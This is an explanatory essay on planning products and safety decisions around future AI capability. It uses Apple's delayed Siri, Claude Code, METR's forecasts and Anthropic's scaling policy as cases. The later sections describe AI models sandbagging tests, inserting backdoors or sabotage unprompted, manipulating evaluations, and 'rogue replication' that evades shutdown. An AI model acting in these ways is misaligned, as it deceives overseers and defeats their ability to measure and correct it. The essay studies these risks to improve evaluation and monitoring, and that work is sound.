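Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025) that the company had planned two designs for Siri. The first was working in-house before the announcement, and Apple was highly confident that it could ship by December 2024, or by spring 2025 at the latest. Engineers then spent months improving it, but it never became reliable enough. In spring 2025, Apple gave up on releasing it and moved to the second design, which extended the new approach across all of Siri. Federighi said Apple was not starting over, because the first design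 made up about half of the second.

In March 2025, Apple said the features would take "longer than we thought" (Axios, *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri*, 2025). A week later, Willison (2025) quoted a Bloomberg report on a leaked internal meeting where a Siri manager said the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. The manager added that competitors might have released it in that state or worse.

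For someone who makes five requests a day, an 80% success rate means a 33% chance of getting through the day without a failure, if failures are independent. At a two-thirds success rate, the chance is 13%. Some failures would also be hard to notice. If Siri picks the wrong flight, the arrival time it gives looks as plausible as the right one, and a user who has to open the email to check gains little from asking.

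Apple reintroduced the abilities in June 2026 as part of a new assistant called Siri AI and released them to the public on September 14, according to its newsroom (Apple, 2026). The release came 27 months after the original announcement and 21 months after the date Apple first planned. Apple was more careful with the second announcement, letting developers test the software the same day and saying from the start that the public version would be a beta. Federighi had promised in 2025 not to give another date until the new design was working well enough in-house.

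Early reactions to the release were mixed. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) said its testers found that the assistant could answer complex questions. Two months later, Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, judged it better than the old Siri but inconsistent and still clearly in a testing phase. Stinson (2026), in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now*, reported trouble with simple jobs like lists and smart-home commands, and explained how to switch back to the old version. Both of these later articles also described improvements under way. All this coverage is based on journalists' impressions, not measurements, so nobody outside Apple knows how far the success rate has risen above 80%.

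### What Siri's delay cost

Customers who had bought new iPhones for the promised features sued. The settlement covers about 37 million phones bought between June 10, 2024, and March 29, 2025, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that Apple's advertisements showed the new Siri as if it already worked, and that buyers would have paid less, or not bought the phones, had they known otherwise. They also cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which likely buyers wanted an improved Siri more than any other AI feature.

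Apple replied that it had already delivered nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features and had said from the start that more would come over time. It agreed to pay $250 million before the court decided who was right, and the judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in July 2026. The settlement is not an admission of liability, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). A hearing on final approval is due in 2027.

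The total is less than $7 for each phone sold, but claimants will get more because most buyers don't claim. In November 2026, lawyers estimated that each claimant would probably receive at least $61 per phone, MacRumors (2026) reported. The lawyers may ask for up to $70 million in fees, and other costs are about $6 million, which would leave about $174 million for customers. At $61 each, that would cover about 2.9 million phones, or 8% of those eligible.

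The settlement is only part of the cost. South Korea's National Pension Service is leading a separate suit for shareholders, who argue that the delays caused billions of dollars in stock market losses. In February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the suit, saying the plaintiff had no support for the claim that fraud caused Apple's share price to fall, according to AppleInsider (2026). Apple also had to do much of the engineering twice, and has not published what that cost.

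The buyers eventually got the new Siri at no extra charge, since it runs on every phone in the settlement. But the most powerful on-device model, which supports more expressive voices and better dictation, needs a newer phone, such as an iPhone 17 Pro. Apple had not promised those features in 2024, but they illustrate a risk of selling hardware for future software. By the time the software is finished, it may need newer hardware. Running Siri AI also costs money, and in November Apple began testing daily limits and paid upgrades for it.

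Siri and Claude Code differed most in what each company had promised. If Claude's programming ability had stopped improving in 2025, Anthropic would still have had a handy tool for running commands. When Siri stalled, Apple had already sold millions of phones with the help of a feature it could not deliver. The contract team would make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it sold subscriptions to its negotiating assistant before the assistant worked.

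### When a general model overtakes a custom one

Apple also seems to have made the opposite error, underestimating how useful other companies' general models would become. In 2024, it designed Apple Intelligence around its own models. Many ran on the phone, and larger ones ran on Apple servers meant to keep personal data private. Siri could pass some questions to ChatGPT if the user agreed.

In January 2026, Google and Apple (2026) announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini, Google's family of general models. Apple said it had concluded, after careful evaluation, that Google's technology was "the most capable foundation" for its models.

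Apple kept the parts that Google could not supply. Siri AI still runs on Apple's devices and servers and relies on Apple's index of the user's personal data and Apple's connections to apps. The contract assistant's documents and permissions would likewise carry over to a new model.

How much the error cost is unclear, because Apple has not published what it spent on its earlier models or how they compared with Gemini on Siri's tasks. Some of the work on those models presumably carried over, because Apple still needs models small enough for a phone. The agreement shows only that, by early 2026, Apple thought it could do better with Google's technology than with its own alone.

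Even people who work with the newest models every day underestimate them. Cherny was once searching for a memory leak, a fault that makes a program use more and more memory. He saved a record of everything the program held in memory and went through it by hand. A colleague asked Claude Code to find the leak, and it wrote a tool to analyse the record and found the fault before Cherny did. Cherny told his interviewers that he has to keep relearning this lesson because part of his thinking is still six months out of date.

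### Four reasons a bet can fail

A product that depends on a future model can fail because the ability it needs never arrives, arrives late, or arrives but isn't reliable enough, or for reasons unrelated to the model. Siri's delay involved at least the last three.

Apple correctly predicted that an assistant could find things in a user's messages and act on them, but expected it too soon. In March 2025, nobody outside the company could have told whether the feature was late or impossible. A team facing the same uncertainty about its own product needs a record of how its test scores have changed from model to model. If the contract team's negotiating assistant passes 4, 7 and then 11 of 20 cases on three successive models, a later model will probably be able to negotiate well enough. If it passes 4, 5 and 4, the team has no good reason to expect the next model to do better.

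Whether a product is reliable enough depends as much on its use as on the model. Claude Code's early users could read the code it wrote and run it to see if it worked, so it could save them time even if it often failed. Siri's users mostly want an answer they don't have to check. An 80% success rate could therefore be good enough for Claude Code and far too low for Siri, a distinction Evans also drew.

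It's harder to say whether Siri needed a better model or a better harness. Federighi blamed the design of the first version, which suggests the harness. Willison guessed that the problem was the small models that run on a phone. The timing gives Willison's guess some support. By June 2025, Apple had the second design working in-house, but not well enough to release, and seven months later it turned to Google for a better model. But Apple kept improving the design throughout, so both changes may have been necessary. Only Apple could settle this, by testing the old model in the new design and the new model in the old one.

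In the European Union, Apple left Siri AI out of the September software for iPhones and iPads for a different reason. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on competition between large technology platforms, and said regulators had rejected all its proposals for complying. That is only Apple's side. But Apple planned to offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU at the same time, so the model's ability can't have been the obstacle. Siri AI was also unavailable in China while Apple worked through regulatory requirements there. Even a perfect forecast of the model's ability would not have predicted either delay.

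Neither company's main bet was on an ability that never came, although Apple wrongly thought its first design could be made good enough. Cherny's forecast that the terminal would soon disappear was also wrong, but it did no damage. Anthropic tried Claude Code on the web, on phones and in desktop apps while keeping the terminal version, so it didn't need to know in advance which people would prefer.

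### Why founders mostly hear about the bets that worked

People ask Cherny for advice because Claude Code succeeded. An engineer who made a similar bet on an ability that models never gained probably has no product to discuss and isn't interviewed. This is survivorship bias, or drawing conclusions from successes because the failures are harder to see.

Suppose 500 startups build for a future model and 500 build for the current one. If 5% of the first group and 10% of the second succeed, 25 startups that bet on the future will succeed. An interviewer who speaks only to their founders will always hear that the bet paid off, even though startups that made it were half as likely to succeed. Judging the advice to build for future models requires knowing how many startups followed it and failed, which nobody appears to have counted.

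The bet might still be worth making if its successes are much larger. If each of the 25 successes is worth three times as much as one in the other group, the first group is worth 50% more in total. An investor who owns shares in all 1,000 startups would then prefer them to build ahead, but a founder with one company and enough money for a year might reasonably prefer the 10% chance.

Cherny acknowledges that half his ideas are bad and that it wasn't obvious at the time that the model would become good at programming. Anthropic could also tolerate failures, because a small team was trying several odd ideas at once and none had to earn enough to cover anyone's salary.

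Surveys of working startups have the same problem. Cherny told Platformer that, at a talk to the latest group of companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator, he asked a couple of hundred people how much of their code Claude Code writes. About half said all of it, and only one said none. But Y Combinator had selected these companies, and few had existed long enough to fail. The answers are good evidence that such startups now rely heavily on AI to write code, but we can't tell from them whether startups that did so early were more likely to survive.

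The well-known failures are unusual too. Siri's history is well documented because Apple is famous, had advertised the feature widely and faced lawsuits that put its conduct on record. A startup that runs out of money while waiting for a better model usually leaves no court filings. So the typical failed bet is probably much smaller than Siri, and the company behind it, unlike Apple, may not survive long enough to deliver late.

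## Safety decisions that depend on present and future capability

A product team only needs to know what a model can do in its own product, but a safety evaluator has to estimate what anyone, including people with better harnesses and larger budgets, could get the model to do for as long as it stays in use. An evaluator whose agent fails to break into a company network should be reassured only if a skilled attacker's agent would fail too.

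### Why a test result expires

A safety evaluation can stop describing the system an attacker would use within months, even if it was correct at the time. Suppose evaluators find in January that a model cannot complete a simulated network attack with 2.5 million tokens. In March, somebody publishes a harness that improves the same model's performance. By June, tokens cost half as much, so an attacker can afford twice as many. In August, the developer improves the model without changing its name.

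A larger token budget alone can change the result of a capability test. In AISI's study of token budgets, the best models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks was about seven times as long with 50 million tokens as with 2.5 million. AISI still uses the smaller limit and a simple harness to compare models over time, and acknowledges that both understate what the models can do. Developers can use such a test to track how fast ability is growing, but not to establish that a model is safe.

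If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests when a better harness appears, and restrict access if the results are worse. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer restrict access, so the original tests have to allow for every later improvement in harnesses.

### What people can draw out, and what deployment can trigger

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a person could achieve by fine-tuning the model, prompting it or building a harness. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do if something in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour that the test did not.

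For the human limit, the developer hires a red team, a group of people who try to misuse the model, and asks whether they are at least as capable as the real attackers. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might try the same thing. They can't match everyone who works on open models. But they can read the same published research as an attacker, so they can keep up if the developer repeats the test regularly.

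A red team can't set the other limit by itself. Suppose a company uses a model to write its software, and the fear is that the model will insert backdoors unprompted. The model might do this badly in a test and well in real work, either on purpose (called sandbagging) or because of a habit from training. The developer therefore needs a stand-in for the model at its most dangerous, and can either prompt a "helpful-only" version, trained to assist with any request, or fine-tune a copy to insert backdoors.

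Helpful-only training probably removes a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance shows up on many training tasks, but it may not remove deliberate failure on a few tasks that matter most. Fine-tuning has a similar weakness when there are few tasks. If a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, and the model underperforms on only one, there is a 50% chance that the training set doesn't include that task.

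Fine-tuning also depends on people who can demonstrate or recognise good work, which was a problem in the experiments with deliberately hidden skills when the examples were poor. If no human grader would think of a model's best strategy, training can instead teach the model to imitate people or exploit the graders' mistakes. Developers can partly compensate by giving graders far more time than the agent took, such as a week to judge five minutes of work.

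A Redwood Research author thought simple prompting was good enough because models at the time were barely capable of targeted sandbagging. That assumption is less safe now. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

### Working out a safety margin

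A company that tests its models at intervals needs an alarm that sounds before they become dangerous, because they may cross the line before the next test. Suppose it decides that stronger safeguards are essential once a model can complete 20-hour cyberattack tasks at 80% reliability, and it tests every six months:

1. At AISI's February 2026 doubling time of 4.7 months, ability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, between tests.
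2. A model that scores just below the alarm must still be below 20 hours six months later. The alarm therefore belongs at 20/2.4, or about 8.3 hours, which is 41% of the danger level.
3. If the test also understates ability sevenfold, a measured 8.3 hours really means 58. The alarm then belongs at about 1.2 hours, or 6% of the danger level.

In general, if D is the danger level, m the months between tests, d the doubling time in months and u the factor by which the test understates ability, the alarm belongs at D/(u × 2^(m/d)). Changing the inputs moves it a long way:

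| Assumptions | Growth before the company can act | Alarm if the test is accurate | Alarm if the test understates ability sevenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every 3 months, doubling every 4.7 | 1.6 times | 64% | 9% |
| Tests every 6 months, doubling every 8 | 1.7 times | 59% | 8% |
| Tests every 6 months, doubling every 4.7 | 2.4 times | 41% | 6% |
| The same, plus 3 months to install safeguards | 3.8 times | 27% | 4% |
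| Tests every 6 months, at twice the pace | 5.9 times | 17% | 2% |

The calculation assumes that growth is smooth and that the time horizon is a good measure of danger. A breakthrough could invalidate the first assumption. The second is also doubtful because AISI's tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack requires, and its simulated networks have no active defenders.

The calculation also assumes that the measurement has no random error. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 162 minutes, with a 95% interval of 75 to 350 minutes. The true figure could be about twice the measured one, so a cautious company would halve the alarm level again.

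The factor of seven may not stay constant either. Recent progress looks faster with the larger token budget, so a small-budget test probably understates the capability of each new generation by more than it did the last. An attacker could also use more than 50 million tokens.

### METR's six-month extrapolation

METR used a more elaborate version of this calculation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous over the next six months, either by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or through "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources to run independently and evades attempts to shut it down.

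The extrapolation had three steps:

1. METR repeatedly resampled its data. Each sample gave one plausible time horizon for the model and one plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models.
2. It projected each sample forward, starting 60 days early in case OpenAI had an equally capable model in-house before the release.
3. For each future date, it took the horizon that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded.

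The model's measured 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, and the worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times as long. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give a ceiling below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for either danger. At that level, agents would probably fail more than half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. METR also found that agents did worse in messy real settings than on its tests. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

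METR checked whether its tests had failed to draw out the model's full capability. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the model's time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. OpenAI's own Codex harness seemed to do worse than METR's. None of these results would have changed the conclusion.

The forecast depended on the trend continuing without a break, and METR had been making such projections for only about eight months. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, including one that OpenAI had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

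OpenAI's next few models stayed below the ceiling. METR later estimated a horizon of about six and a half hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, although changes to the test make the comparison rough.

### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires both adjustments in the worked example. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, at least matching what realistic misusers could manage, and to reduce the chance that a model hides its ability. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for ability that improves after the test, tests that drew out too little of the model's ability, and safeguards that people get around. Under the code, companies also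 estimate when a model will reach the next level of risk, but they choose the size of the margin themselves.

Anthropic's rules have become less specific about margins. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model without stronger safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, without giving a number for that distance. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy paired each level of ability with the protections needed to keep risk acceptable, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not meet them. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

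The current version, in force since July 2026, calls for a "strong argument" that risks are low. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but the main text sets no numerical margin and no standard for elicitation.

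Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. Just before a new report comes out, the previous one could therefore describe models from seven months ago. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, it would have grown about 2.8-fold since then. To shorten the gap, Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

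Some proposed rules limit the computation used in training instead of testing ability. MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Elicitation weakens these limits too, because using more computation on each task can partly make up for less training. In a study, a MIRI fellow found that the gains level off, so extra inference is unlikely to make a 10²⁴ model as capable as one trained with a thousand times more computation. A limit on training still needs some margin. Developers could also use long, expensive runs of one model to produce training data for a better one, and falling prices make this easier, but the fellow could not tell from public data whether they do so.

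### Acting on expected progress

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that automates research. The company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The policy defines dramatic acceleration as when "we observe or expect double the rate of progress", with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

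Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. If models normally improve in a year as much as they would from a 9-fold increase in computation, doubling the rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase. The doubling is relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

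In November 2026, Anthropic announced in its share prospectus that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how the company's position had changed:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August | Early signs point to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
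| November 2 | It has missed one before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | It has met the threshold |

Anthropic based the last decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. The November 9 and 10 statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading.

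The main reason to act on expectations is that test scores can show that progress has doubled only after researchers have built the models that earned those scores. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in Anthropic's private August report implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

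Nobody can measure the difference between 1.97 and 2. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's later estimate that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic could have waited a long time for a clear observation of 2.

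Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks progress had already crossed the threshold by early November. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

The case against relying on expectations is that outsiders can't check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner points out that the removed evidence included forecasts for future models, and that Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

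Weaknesses in earlier evidence give some reason to want better evidence. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Informed forecasts can also be badly wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

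Anthropic does not have to stop training when a model meets the threshold. It plans ambitious security research, more systematic alignment tests, and "eyes on everything" monitoring, in which AI searches records of all critical development work for threats from staff and from AI systems. An outside expert must review its reports on this work. The policy also recommends much stronger protections for the whole industry, but Anthropic will not commit to following them alone. If Anthropic has a model that meets the threshold, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it promises to delay development until it has a strong safety argument.

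### Acting too late and acting too early

In the worked example, being wrong about the sevenfold correction can have serious consequences in either direction. If the company sets its alarm at 41% of the danger level but the test understates ability sevenfold, the models will have been above the danger level for about seven months when the alarm sounds. If it sets the alarm at 6% but the test is accurate, the alarm will sound 19 months before the models reach the danger level instead of six, so the company may impose 13 months of unnecessary restrictions.

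Those restrictions can do harm because security teams use the same abilities as attackers. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. A developer that blocks all such work for a year leaves vulnerabilities for someone else to find. It may also lose customers to a less careful competitor, in which case the restriction does little to reduce the danger.

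A simple rule is to adopt a restriction when the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost. A restriction that costs $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm is worthwhile if the chance of that harm is above 2%. The worst harms from AI could be far larger than $1 billion, so the rule tends to favour acting early. But it would justify almost any restriction if the imagined harm were large enough, so the company still needs evidence for the probability.

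The company can reduce both errors by responding in stages. The best models already had horizons of about 2 hours on AISI's small-budget test, so an alarm set at 1.2 hours would have gone off by now. A sensible first response is to run a better test, with 50 million tokens and a stronger harness. At AISI's average cost of about $10 a run, this is far cheaper than a year of restrictions. The company can wait if the larger test gives a horizon of 3 hours, but if it gives 14, the model is already past the 8.3-hour alarm and the company should install the safeguards. Anthropic's policy suggests a similar approach for automated research, with earlier thresholds that trigger "less demanding versions" of its protections.

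A staged plan works only if the company follows it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that developers will change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and that they will act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He would prefer them to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to matter, which is harder if thresholds are often triggered for no good reason.

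A developer may also decide that a safeguard is necessary without having one that works. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, highlights Anthropic's disclosure that one of its safety filters had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Safeguards that work only because models are still bad at something also need regular retesting, because they can fail when models improve.

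### Building AI tools for safety research now or later

People who work on AI safety face the same choice as product teams. They could build tools on today's models, for example to search agents' records for signs of sabotage, design tests or run experiments. Or they could wait for models that might do the same work with far less help.

The best argument for waiting is that research is getting much faster. Cotra estimates that AI may now speed up the work of Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. She starts from the doubled rate of progress. Part of that progress comes from more computing power, so for the total rate to double, better methods must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive, and more as the easy ideas run out. She calls the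 tenfold estimate very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure.

If safety research works the same way, a tenfold gain in labour with no extra computation would speed it up only about threefold, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2. Waiting for better models would then help less than it first appears, unless safety teams also get more computing power.

Timing matters even more for safety tools than for products, because a delay that would lose a product sales may cause a safety tool to miss the period when it is most needed. Suppose a tool for detecting sabotage would take six months to build now, but only 18 days if the team waits a year for models that make the work ten times as fast. If models capable of serious sabotage arrive in 18 months, the tool will be ready in time under either plan, and waiting saves more than five months of work. If they arrive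 in nine months, a team that waits will have no tool for the first three and a half months after their arrival.

Another reason to start early is that evaluators may later need a detector they already trust. Anthropic anticipates in its policy that, once research is largely automated, AI systems may do much of the work behind its risk assessments. Evaluators would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence. A detector built on an older model that people have studied for a year gives evaluators a separate check. But an older model may be too weak to understand what a newer one has done, so the team should keep testing it on harder cases.

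Stronger models also won't necessarily do good safety research just because they can. Redwood Research says its analysis of elicitation applies to getting powerful agents to do safety work. The same problem with graders arises here, because people who can't tell an excellent study from a plausible one can't train or select for excellent ones. Experts need time to develop tasks with known answers, and although a better model may shorten that work, it can't be trusted to grade its own answers.

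Early records would also help catch sabotage. Redwood Research argues that a model would look suspicious if it inserted unusually many bugs into important safety work, and that if it underperformed at every kind of research, a great many engineers would be trying to improve it. To notice that a model is inserting unusually many bugs, a team needs to know how well similar models do on comparable work.

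Building a tool now that plans and runs experiments on models risks wasted code, and the tool can speed up the development of more dangerous models as easily as it speeds up safety research. A collection of agent records with planted acts of sabotage is harder to misuse that way, and it will still be useful when the models change. A safety team with limited time could begin with the collection and a simple detector, measure how many of the planted acts each new model finds, and put off the elaborate automation until a model can make good use of it.
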